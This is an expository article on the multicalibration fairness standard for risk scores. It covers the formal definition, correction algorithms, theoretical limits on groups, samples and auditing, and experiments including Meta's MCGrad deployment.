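# Criticisms and limits of Omer Reingold's multicalibration approach to fairness

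## What multicalibration guarantees

Multicalibration is a fairness standard for algorithms that give people risk scores, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan or a patient will survive five years. It requires the scores to match outcomes, on average, both across the whole population and within a large collection of overlapping groups. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The paper was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Multicalibration* (2018).

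Reingold is a computer scientist at Stanford University with a background in complexity theory, the study of what computers can do with limited resources. The Simons Foundation named Reingold director of a new research programme (*Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2020). Reingold later described the most common fairness tests as also the weakest (*New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*, 2021). These tests compare two groups on average, but people within a group differ, so an algorithm can treat both groups alike on average and still discriminate against some of their members.

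An algorithm can discriminate because its training data already favour some people over others, or because the learning process adds a bias that the data do not support. A lender's model might learn in detail which majority customers repay but lump a small minority together, because errors about the minority barely change the overall error rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set out to prevent this added bias, and their guarantee takes the data as given.

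### Calibration and a loan example

A score is calibrated if, among people given score v, a fraction of about v have the predicted outcome. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain the idea with weather forecasts. On days when a calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. This makes the forecast useful for decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 0.1, and someone with only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to apply the same rule to the forecast.

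Unfortunately a nearly useless score can also be calibrated. Giving everybody the population average is enough, as Gopalan and Hu point out.

A lender's model could give a score of 0.5 to all 1,000 loan applicants in a group, even though half are well qualified and each have a 0.9 probability of repaying, while the rest each have a 0.1 probability. About 450 of the well-qualified applicants and 50 of the others would repay, or about 500 in total, so the score is calibrated. If the lender requires a score of 0.7, it refuses everyone, including the 500 well-qualified applicants.

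Suppose another group has the same mix of applicants, but the model correctly scores its members at 0.9 and 0.1. Its scores are calibrated for that group too. The two groups have the same repayment rate, but qualified people get loans in only one of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a more extreme version of this case, in which the true probabilities are 1 and 0 and everyone gets a score of 1/2.

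Checking calibration on the badly scored group as a whole will never expose the problem, but checking it on the qualified half will, because those applicants have a score of 0.5 and a repayment rate of 0.9. The remedy is to require calibration in the qualified half as well. The lender does not know who is qualified, since that is what it wants to predict, but some simple rule based on recorded features such as income, past debts and years in a job may pick out the qualified half fairly well. Multicalibration requires calibration in every group that a chosen family of such rules can identify.

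### The formal definition

The definition needs some notation:

- p*(i) is the true probability of the outcome for person i, given the available information. Nobody ever observes it. The data contain only the outcome itself, yes or no.
- p(i) is the score that the model gives to person i.
- C is the group class, the collection of groups to which the guarantee applies.
- α is the tolerance, the calibration error that the definition permits.
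- γ is the minimum group size. Every group in C must contain at least a fraction γ of the population.

A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of S, the remaining members with any given score v have an average p* within α of v. It is multicalibrated for C, up to α, if it is α-calibrated on every S in C. The definition allows setting people aside because some scores will belong to too few of a group's members to check.

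In a population of 100,000 people with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, C can contain only groups of 10,000 or more. In a group of 10,000, up to 500 people may fall outside the guarantee. Among the rest, those who score 0.7 must have an average true probability between 0.65 and 0.75. In the loan example, once the qualified half is in C, the flat score of 0.5 fails because it is off by 0.4, well above the 0.05 allowed.

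The class C can be large even when its rules are simple. With 20 yes-or-no features, the rules that fix the value of one or two features define 800 groups. These groups overlap by design, and each person belongs to 210 of them. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) places multicalibration between group fairness, which compares the average treatment of a few groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar individuals. If C contains only the whole population, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. As C grows, the scores have to come closer to p*, at least as measured by the rules in C.

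Papers define the tolerance differently. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan average the error over everybody with score v and count non-members of the group as zero. If a group makes up a tenth of the people at some score and its members' scores are off by 0.4, the error on this measure is 0.04. Later papers often report a single figure, the multicalibration error ε, which is the sum of size-weighted errors of this kind across score values for the worst group. A small ε therefore protects a small group less than an equally small α in the 2017 definition.

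### Learning by correction

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces multicalibrated scores. In outline it works like this:

1. Start with any scores, for instance 0.5 for everyone, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bins.
2. For each group in C and each bin, collect the group's members whose scores fall in that bin. Skip the bin if it holds too few of them.
3. Compare their average score with their average outcome in the data.
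4. If the gap is larger than the tolerance allows, add the gap to the score of each of these people, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat until a full pass through the groups and bins finds no such gap. Then give everyone in the same bin the same score.

In the earlier example, 1,000 applicants all score 0.5. Suppose C contains the whole group and its qualified half. Of the 500 qualified applicants, 450 repaid, an average outcome of 0.9. The gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the algorithm raises all 500 scores to 0.9. When it next checks the whole group, only the other 500 applicants remain in the bin around 0.5. Of these, 50 repaid, so the gap is −0.4 and the algorithm lowers their scores to 0.1. Every score is now right, even though the unqualified half is not itself a group in C.

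The process ends even though the groups overlap and fixing one may create a gap in another that was fine before. The proof uses the mean squared distance between the scores and p*. If the people in a correction make up a fraction m of the population and the gap is δ, shifting their scores by δ lowers this distance by m × δ². In the example, the distance starts at 0.4² = 0.16. The first correction involves half the applicants, so it removes 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, and the other correction removes the remaining 0.08. The algorithm ignores small gaps and nearly empty bins, so each correction lowers the distance by at least a fixed amount. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, the number of corrections is limited. Small errors in averages estimated from data slow this progress but do not reverse it, as long as the estimates are good enough.

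The finished predictor is the starting scores plus a list of corrections. To score a new applicant, it goes down the list and applies each correction whose group includes the applicant and whose bin contains the applicant's current score. The starting scores can come from a model already in use, in which case the algorithm is a form of post-processing that adjusts the model's outputs without retraining it. Finding the groups that need correction can take a lot of computation when C is large.

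### The cost in accuracy

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that requiring multicalibration makes predictions at most slightly worse. For any set H of predictors, there is a predictor that is multicalibrated for C and whose mean squared error is at most 6α larger than that of the best predictor in H. This holds whether error is measured against p* or actual outcomes, because using outcomes adds the same amount of unavoidable randomness to every predictor's error, which cancels in the comparison.

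For each predictor h in H, the proof adds to the group class the sets of people to whom h gives roughly the same score. Consider the people to whom h gives 0.6 and the multicalibrated predictor gives 0.7. Since the multicalibrated predictor is calibrated on the set of people with h = 0.6, the average true probability among those to whom it gives 0.7 is close to 0.7. If everyone in a set gets the same score, squared error is lowest when that score is the set's average true probability, so 0.7 gives a lower error than 0.6. The same comparison works for every other pair of scores, so the multicalibrated predictor's squared error is no higher than h's for any pair, apart from small losses due to the tolerance.

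With α = 0.01, the 6α bound is 0.06. This is useful but not tiny, since the flat score in the loan example, which ignored everything about the applicants, had a squared distance of only 0.16 from the truth. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 never produces a squared distance above 0.25, so the bound becomes uninformative once α passes about 0.04. The bound describes the worst case, and the correction argument suggests that the loss of accuracy is typically smaller, because each well-estimated correction to an existing model reduces its squared error.

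More fundamentally, the two goals fit together because the true probabilities p* are perfectly calibrated on every group, so a model that got every p* right would be multicalibrated for any choice of C. A model that only approximates p* may still be miscalibrated. Fairness in this sense means being accurate about everyone the rules in C can pick out.

### Multiaccuracy, indistinguishability and omnipredictors

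Multiaccuracy, a weaker standard from the same 2017 paper, requires the average score to match the average outcome in every group of the class, but not at each score value. A model that swapped the loan scores, giving 0.1 to the qualified half and 0.9 to the rest, would pass on that group because its overall average would still be right, although its scores would be badly miscalibrated.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim, Reingold and colleagues, 2020) generalises multicalibration. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no test in a chosen class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated by flipping a coin for each person, weighted according to that person's score.

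Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. If the board sees only patient files and outcomes, the requirement is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy. If it also sees each sampled patient's score, the requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Stricter versions let the board query the program about other patients or read its code. This framing helps with an old puzzle about p*. A patient either survives five years or does not, and nobody can rerun the five years to measure a probability. Nature may be deterministic, in which case every p* is really 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues do not need to settle this, because their standard requires only that the scores be a model of the world that no test in the class can refute from the data.

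An omnipredictor is a predictor whose scores can be converted into good decisions for many different loss functions, which are ways of weighing mistakes. A simple rule converts each score into a decision without going back to the data, and the resulting decisions are almost as good as those of the best rule in some benchmark class.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021), which Reingold coauthored, motivates this with an example from infectious disease. A wrong prediction matters far more when deciding whether someone may work in a nursing home than when deciding whether they may go for a stroll, and it would be convenient to train one model for both decisions. The paper proves that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that meet a mild smoothness condition, with C as the benchmark class. This was surprising because the definition of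 multicalibration does not mention losses. The result does not extend to every non-convex loss.

The converse does not hold. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, including Reingold, showed in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) that an omnipredictor can get even the overall average badly wrong. Suppose half of all applicants are certain to repay and half are certain to default, and no rule in the benchmark class can separate them better than chance. Scoring everyone 0.5 then does about as well as any benchmark rule. Now change the score to 1 for exactly those who will repay. Each changed score is closer to the truth, so the decisions based on it get no worse and the predictor is still an omnipredictor. But the average score is now 0.75, while the repayment rate is 0.5. A lender who wants accurate scores for each group therefore has to require them directly, because good decisions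 under many loss functions do not ensure them.

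## What has been proved about groups, data and computation

### The choice of groups

Multicalibration protects only the groups in C. If a lender's class contains groups based on income and past debts but none based on postcode, the scores can be badly wrong for a whole neighbourhood and still be multicalibrated. They can also be badly wrong for any group that makes up less than γ of the population, even one in C.

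Scores can be multicalibrated on groups that together cover everybody and still be wrong on average for the whole population. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Three types of people are equally common, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. C contains two groups, one made up of types 1 and 2 and the other of types 2 and 3. The true probabilities average 0.5 in each group, so a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated, yet the average over the whole population is 0.6. The error would come to light if someone thought to add the whole population to C.

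Poor data cause a deeper problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that multicalibration may guarantee little when the recorded features cannot identify the qualified members of a group, or when too few members received loans in the past. In the extreme case, the lender in the earlier loan example records only whether someone belongs to the badly scored group. Since p* depends on the available information, every member of that group then has a p* of 0.5. The flat score of 0.5 matches p* exactly, even though it shut out 500 qualified applicants.

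No small sample is enough to achieve multicalibration if C contains every possible group. C would then include the people who score 0.5 but have a true probability above 0.6, and the scores are not calibrated on that group. The same argument works at every score, so nearly everyone would need a nearly perfect score. An auditor also cannot pick the groups after seeing the outcomes. The people who repaid always did better than their scores predicted, and this alone does not show whether the model overlooked them or they were lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore count only groups that a simple rule could have picked out from the data in advance.

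Measuring calibration involves other choices besides C. In *On the Richness of Calibration*, Höltgen and Williamson (2023) identify four decisions behind calibration measures in general: whether to group people by their features or by their predicted scores, how large to make the groups, whether to use fixed bins or overlapping neighbourhoods, and how to combine the groups' errors into one number. Larger groups give steadier averages but hide more of the differences within them. Grouping by predicted score is partly a habit from weather forecasting, where evaluators had only forecasts and outcomes, and forecasters used round figures such as multiples of 10%.

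Höltgen and Williamson hold that there is no "correct" way of grouping. Two auditors could examine the same model on the same data and disagree without either making a mistake. A claim that a model is multicalibrated therefore means little unless readers know which groups and bins its makers used.

### Finding the miscalibrated group

The original correction algorithm goes through the groups one at a time, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. This is not a problem with 800 groups, but rules that fix the values of four out of 100 yes-or-no features define about 63 million groups.

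A faster algorithm would have to find a miscalibrated group without checking the whole list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this and weak agnostic learning are equally hard. A weak agnostic learner finds a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given class predicts them noticeably better than chance. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the labels perfectly.

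Such a learner can do the searching for a multicalibration algorithm, roughly as follows:

1. Take the people with scores near v, and label each of them with the difference between outcome and score.
2. If the scores of some group in C are too low or too high there, membership of that group correlates with the labels.
3. The learner then returns a rule that also correlates with the labels. The rule need not match any group in C.
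4. Shift the scores in the direction that the rule indicates. This brings them closer to p*, so the process must end, just as it does with the original corrections.

Conversely, multicalibrated scores solve the learning problem. Suppose half of all labels are "yes", and C contains a group, making up half the population, in which 60% are "yes". Outside the group 40% are "yes", so guessing from membership alone is right 60% of the time. If the scores are multicalibrated for this group and for the whole population, they average 0.6 inside the group and 0.4 outside, so their average distance from 0.5 is at least 0.1. Because the scores are calibrated, guessing "yes" for scores above 0.5 and "no" otherwise is right for a fraction 0.5 + |v − 0.5| of the people with score v. Over the whole population, these guesses are therefore right at least 60% of the time, which matches guessing from membership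 without requiring anyone to know which group to use.

This limits how fast a multicalibration algorithm can be, because agnostic learning is hard. Cryptographers believe that some functions are quick to compute with a secret key, but that no fast algorithm without the key can tell their outputs from coin flips. Suppose C contains one group for each possible key, and the outcomes follow one of these functions. A fast multicalibration algorithm would then predict the outcomes better than chance without the key, contradicting that belief. Under assumptions of this kind, any algorithm that works for every class and every pattern of outcomes takes at least about |C|^t time, for some constant t above 0.

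This is not a problem for a lender with a few hundred groups. The constant t may be well below 1, and many classes are structured enough to allow a much faster search. The obstacle appears as C approaches the ideal of containing every group that anyone could identify efficiently, where the guarantee would also be most attractive.

### The number of samples

The original algorithm needs about log|C| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5) people with known outcomes. The number of groups has little effect, since going from 800 groups to 63 million multiplies this number by less than 3. Precision has a much larger effect, as halving α multiplies the number by about 45 and making γ ten times smaller multiplies it by about 32.

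Part of this data requirement comes from using the same sample repeatedly. Each correction changes who has which score, and so changes which averages the algorithm checks next. If it keeps using one sample, it may correct for chance patterns in that sample. Drawing a new sample for every correction would solve the problem but require a great deal of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead used techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person in the sample can affect the algorithm's results. Multiaccuracy avoids the problem because its checks, one average for each group, are known in advance. It needs only about log|C| / (α²γ) samples.

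Some of the data requirement is unavoidable. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed for measured calibration errors to be within ε of the true ones for every predictor under consideration. The number grows at least in proportion to 1/(γψε²), where γ is the smallest share of the population that a group can make up and still count, and ψ is the smallest share of a group that can have a given score and still count. Suppose a lender wants a precision of 0.05 for groups that make up 1% of the population, at scores that a tenth of the group receive. Only one person in 1,000 is in a given group and has a given score, and the lender needs about 400 such people, so it needs a sample of about 400,000.

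*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that about ε^-3 samples are necessary and sufficient to achieve multicalibration error ε when the number of groups may grow with 1/ε. Plain calibration needs only about ε^-2, because it is enough to estimate the population average and predict it for everyone. The original multicalibration algorithm needs about ε^-7 by the same measure of error, so most of its sample requirement comes from the algorithm rather than from multicalibration itself. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration needs 8,000 samples, plain calibration 400 and the original algorithm 1.28 billion.

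The remaining gap between 400 and 8,000 samples is real. The proof constructs about 1/ε types of people whose true probabilities rise in small steps, and a modest number of groups that force any multicalibrated predictor to estimate nearly all the types separately. Each type takes about ε^-2 samples, so at ε = 0.05 roughly 20 types need 400 samples each, or 8,000 in total. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the rate falls back to ε^-2. This is because k groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells and one can estimate the average in each, although 20 groups can already produce about a million cells.

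The guarantee is weaker for minorities, because ε limits a group's error multiplied by its share of the population. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 within a group that makes up a tenth of the population requires setting ε to 0.005, which raises ε^-3 from 8,000 to 8 million.

### Fixed scores and very large classes

The first method to need only ε^-3 samples draws a new random score each time someone applies. Noarov and Roth (2026) object in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that two identical people can then get different scores by chance. Randomness also makes a model harder to audit and its decisions harder to reproduce. The best earlier method with fixed scores needed about ε^-6 samples, or 64 million at ε = 0.05.

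Drawing a randomized model's scores once and keeping them can make the model miscalibrated. Suppose half of all applicants are of a type that never repays and half are of a type that always does. The model gives the first type a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 2/3 otherwise. It gives the second type a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 1/3 otherwise. A third of the people who score 1/3 repay, as do two-thirds of those who score 2/3, so the random scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the model draws one score for each type and keeps it, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

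Fixing the coin flips causes trouble when a type is common enough for a single flip to matter. One can estimate the repayment rate of a very common type directly, and fixing the flips for very rare types does little harm because their errors average out, but many types fall in between. Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each type's average outcome, which narrows as the type appears more often in the data, and keep the random scores close to that interval. The scores of common types can then be only slightly wrong once the coin flips are fixed. This gives each person a fixed score at the optimal rate of about ε^-3.

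This method still lists every group. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studied classes too large to list. The algorithm can access such a class only through a routine that takes weighted data and returns the rule in the class that fits it best. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of people that its rules can divide in every possible way. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ samples, whereas a learner that can list the class, or a finite approximation to it, needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With ε = 0.05 and d = 400, Okoroafor's algorithm needs about 3.2 million samples and the learner that can list the class needs about 168,000.

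When d is at least about 1/ε, no algorithm that makes a reasonable number of calls to the routine can avoid the extra requirement in general. The proof relies on hiding the informative rules among exponentially many random ones, so that the routine never returns them. A lender's decision trees are not built to hide informative rules, so an algorithm that exploits their structure might do better. Okoroafor's result is also a large improvement from a practical standpoint, since earlier algorithms of this kind needed ε^-7 or worse.

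### Checking someone else's scores

A regulator who receives a finished model has to estimate its multicalibration error, and Okoroafor proved that this can be harder than training a multicalibrated model. For some classes, there is a fast way to learn multicalibrated scores, but estimating the error of a given predictor is NP-hard, even if the estimate may be off by a small constant factor. This means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

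Finding the group with the largest error is hard because a group's error adds up the gaps at all score values, whether the scores there are too high or too low. With 20 values, the search has to cover about a million combinations of too high and too low. Swap multicalibration, a stricter standard, lets the auditor choose a different group at each score value. The search then splits into separate problems, and 40 calls to the learning routine are enough for the same 20 values.

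The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a regulator can approve any model whose swap error is low. A model with a high swap error may have either a high or a low ordinary error. Checking the swap error also takes more data. With 20 score values and the same d and ε as before, the known bounds are about 3.2 million samples for the swap error and 168,000 for the ordinary error.

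Derhake and colleagues considered another measure, how far the scores would have to move to become perfectly multicalibrated. In general, no finite sample is enough to estimate this distance. In their three-type example, a score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated, so the distance is 0. If the third type's true probability rises very slightly above 0.8, the average in the second group is no longer exactly 0.5, and the only perfectly multicalibrated scores are the true probabilities. The distance then jumps to about 0.3, even though the change in probability is too small to detect from the sample. Similar jumps occur for weaker standards, including the two discussed below.

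Derhake and colleagues remove the jump by also requiring calibration on all intersections of groups. Type 2 then counts as its own group, so the flat score fails from the start. This is practical with a few groups, but the number of intersections can grow exponentially with the number of groups. The original result matters less to a regulator who asks only whether the scores are approximately calibrated on each group, because a tiny change in the true probabilities changes the calibration errors only slightly.

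### Cheaper standards

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, answered the cost objection with a ladder of standards between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Kim is one of the authors of the original paper. Let c be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, p the score and y the outcome. Degree-k multicalibration requires, for every group in C and every power j from 0 to k − 1, that the population average of

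c × p^j × (y − p)

lies within α of 0. With j = 0 this is multiaccuracy. Adding j = 1 catches the swapped loan scores described earlier, which gave 0.1 to qualified applicants and 0.9 to the rest. Within that group the average of p × (y − p) is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.32.

Degree 2 also rules out overconfidence within groups. When the condition holds exactly, the average of p² in a group equals the average of p × p*, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of p² is at most the average of p*². Since the averages of p and p* are also equal, the scores in the group cannot vary more than the true probabilities. For example, if all members of a group have the same chance of repaying, the model must give them all the same score.

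Degree 2 does not ensure that each score matches the repayment rate of the people who receive it. Suppose a quarter of a group score 0.3, half score 0.5 and a quarter score 0.7, and their repayment rates are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Every score is off by 0.1, but the errors cancel in both averages, so the model passes. A lender that uses these scores to accept anyone with at least an even chance of repaying would mistakenly lend to the half who score 0.5.

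The advantage of low-degree multicalibration is largest when there are many possible outcomes, such as a list of diagnoses. The bounds in the 2022 paper grow exponentially with the number of outcomes for full multicalibration but only polynomially for the low-degree version. The gap is smaller with yes-or-no outcomes. Noarov and Roth's results cover any finite list of tests of this type, with a bound of about ε^-2 times the logarithm of the number of tests, so the bound for a low-degree standard is still smaller by a factor of about 1/ε.

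Calibrated multiaccuracy, another compromise, requires predictions to have the right average in every group but to be calibrated only over the population as a whole. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025), which Reingold coauthored, recommends it as the "Goldilocks zone" and acknowledges that full multicalibration has a "high computational price". Standard regression and calibration software is enough to achieve calibrated multiaccuracy.

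It works well for prediction because the guessing argument above requires only correct group averages and overall calibration. Multiaccuracy alone is too weak for this. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a case in which some rule in C is right 75% of the time, yet a multiaccurate predictor's scores carry no information about the labels. Höltgen and Williamson find the name confusing, since a multiaccurate model can be badly wrong about everyone.

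Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, gave the first proof that calibrated multiaccuracy needs less data than multicalibration, though the difference is modest. With relatively few groups, it takes about ε^-2.5 samples if the scores may be random and ε^-8/3 if they must be fixed. At ε = 0.05, that is about 1,800 and 2,900 samples, compared with 8,000 for multicalibration. The advantage disappears once the logarithm of the number of groups reaches about 1/ε. The method for fixed scores can also take exponential time, so for now a lender who wants fast training with the fewest samples would have to accept random scores.

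Calibrated multiaccuracy does not guarantee calibration within each group, which was the reason for introducing multicalibration as a fairness standard. Suppose a model scores borrowers in two equally large groups, and in each group half the members score 0.3 and half score 0.7. In group A the repayment rates at these scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and in group B they are 0.2 and 0.8. In both groups the average score and the overall repayment rate are 0.5, and across the whole population 30% of those who score 0.3 repay and 70% of those who score 0.7 do. The model therefore satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, although a score of 0.7 means a 60% chance of repayment for a member of group A and an 80% chance for a member of group B.

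## What experiments on real data found

For several years, few experiments tested multicalibration, despite a large body of theory. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, complained in a November 2024 post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog that the work was "heavily theoretical". It had far fewer empirical results than conformal prediction, another way to attach guarantees to uncertain predictions. Hullman had heard several theorists say that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could just use a multicalibrated model, but doubted that many researchers had enough data for one.

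In the first broad test, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) used nine datasets: five tables (on income, bank marketing, credit card default, mortgage applications and medical visits), two collections of text and two of images. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60. They compared models from ordinary training with models that were also corrected after training, and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

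Some of the corrections were classical recalibration methods, which ignore groups. Isotonic regression, for example, fits one rising curve for everybody that converts each score into the outcome rate observed near it. The others were the original multicalibration algorithm and a newer family of algorithms by Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao, which treats the task as a game between a player who sets the scores and an opponent who looks for miscalibrated groups.

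### Splitting the data

A neural network often fits its training data so closely that its scores look almost perfectly calibrated on that data, even for small groups. A multicalibration algorithm run on the same data then finds nothing to correct, although calibration errors would appear with new people. The correction step therefore needs data the model has not seen, which leaves less for training.

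On the mortgage data, neural networks had the lowest error for the worst-off group when 40% of the data was used for correction, but the highest accuracy when only 10% was. Accuracy was about 2% lower with the larger share. Hansen and colleagues also tried using all the data for both training and correction. This worked about as well for most models on the mortgage data, but on the credit card data it often raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1.

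### Ordinary training was hard to beat

The table gives results for the medical dataset. Each cell shows the worst group's calibration error, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Random forest | 0.083 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.101 (86.0%) | 0.084 (86.2%) |
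| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.090 (86.6%) | 0.097 (86.3%) |
| Decision tree | 0.166 (85.0%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.186 (83.8%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 (85.7%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.218 (84.7%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and no correction gave them a statistically significant improvement. The other three started out badly calibrated, and the original algorithm improved them a lot. Isotonic regression gave naive Bayes most of the same gain, but it made the decision tree and the support vector machine slightly worse.

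The original algorithm's results are the same in every row. Hansen and colleagues let the correction step use up to 100% of the training data and reported the setting with the lowest worst-group error on separate validation data. That setting probably gave all the training data to the correction step, so the underlying model no longer mattered. The resulting scores were not very informative. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 16.9% of people in this dataset have the outcome, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 83.1% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the corrected models. Choosing settings by calibration error alone can favour uninformative scores like these.

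On three of the other tabular datasets, the well-calibrated models improved by at most 0.01. The mortgage data were an exception, with improvements of roughly 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks. Hansen and colleagues' conclusion that these algorithms do not improve simple neural networks on tabular data is therefore slightly too strong.

There is a theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to do well. Correcting a large gap in a sizeable group would noticeably lower the mean squared error, so a flexible model that has nearly minimised that error has no such gaps left. This reasoning is much weaker for small groups, because correcting their scores barely changes the error. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population and its scores are all off by 0.1, fixing them lowers the mean squared error by only 0.005 × 0.1² = 0.00005, which is easily lost in the noise of training.

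Larger models benefited more. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments on text and images. For an image model that looks for cancer in tissue scans, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it further, to 0.032. On product reviews, the original algorithm did better than isotonic regression, with an error of 0.047 against 0.078, but it lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

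These gains depended heavily on the settings. Across 30 combinations of table and model, the game-based algorithms needed at least 15 different configurations to get their best results, and many configurations did no better than the original model. Isotonic regression is fast and has no settings to choose, so Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a method like this first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

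Adjusting everyone's scores with the same curve works when a model is overconfident about most groups in the same way, but it cannot help when the model's scores are too high for some groups and too low for others. For example, if a score of 0.7 means a 60% chance of repayment in one group and an 80% chance in another, any curve that corrects one group's scores makes the other's worse.

### The limits of a short list of groups

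The theory covers large classes of groups, but Hansen and colleagues tested at most 20 groups per dataset, and these were the same groups they had corrected the models for. A lender can use their results to judge whether correction is worthwhile for a known list of groups, but a model that does well on 20 groups may still fail on one of the 800 that pairs of features can define.

The experiments used a list of groups because one can nearly always find a miscalibrated group by picking out the people a model got wrong. They do not show whether correcting for a much richer class of groups would also help the groups that people care about.

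Small groups also make the measurements noisy. The medical dataset has about 11,000 people, so a group at the study's minimum size of 0.5% has about 55 members, and only some of those are in the test data. Even with all 55 and an outcome rate of 17%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 0.05. A worst-group error of 0.08 could be largely due to chance, especially as it is the highest of many noisy figures. Hansen and colleagues averaged over several ways of splitting the training data but kept the test set fixed, so their margins of error leave out this source of noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, found that multicalibration measures are mostly noise unless they account for how much each group's figure would vary by chance.

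### Deployment at Meta

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built an algorithm called MCGrad that does not need a list of groups. Users choose features, such as age and country, and the algorithm searches for combinations of them where scores are miscalibrated. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. MCGrad gives the trees the model's current score as an extra feature. A tree can then pick out a slice such as people under 30 in France with scores near 0.7, and multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within slices of this kind.

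Like the original algorithm, MCGrad then repeats the process with the new scores. It stops when another round would raise the error on data held back for checking. If the first round would raise that error, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged.

On 11 public datasets, Tax and colleagues compared methods for correcting a logistic regression model. Using groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 54% on average, the original algorithm by 36% and isotonic regression by 16%. They then measured the error over a far larger set of groups, generated by combining features. MCGrad reduced this error by 56%, but the original algorithm, which was given only the hand-picked groups, reduced it by 1.4%. Correcting the model for a short list of groups apparently did little for other groups.

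Tax and colleagues present their results as contradicting Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression often does about as well as multicalibration algorithms and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the worst group's error, whereas Tax and colleagues divided each group's error by the amount that chance would produce. Suppose a group's scores are around 0.5 and are off by 0.01. This gap is twice its standard error with 10,000 people and 20 times its standard error with a million. In a very large dataset, an algorithm can therefore greatly reduce the second measure by removing errors that barely affect the first. MCGrad reduced the second measure by 93% on a census dataset with 3.2 million records but by only 2.8% on the medical dataset, where Hansen and colleagues had also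 found little to correct.

Accuracy may have improved for another reason. Logistic regression is a simple model, and adding hundreds of trees to it would probably improve its predictions even if calibration were not the goal.

The results from live products do not have this weakness, because the models on Meta's Looper platform already used boosted trees. In randomised tests, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, a classical method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. Meta then switched those 24 models to MCGrad. Tax and colleagues also evaluated 120 production models on another platform. Overall calibration error fell in 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%. The median gain on a standard measure of how well a model finds positive cases was only 0.3%. Calibration got worse by at least 8% in a tenth of the models, and by at least 26% in a tenth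 of the 65 models in a later round. Tax and colleagues checked a sample of the failures and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in specifying the training and test data.

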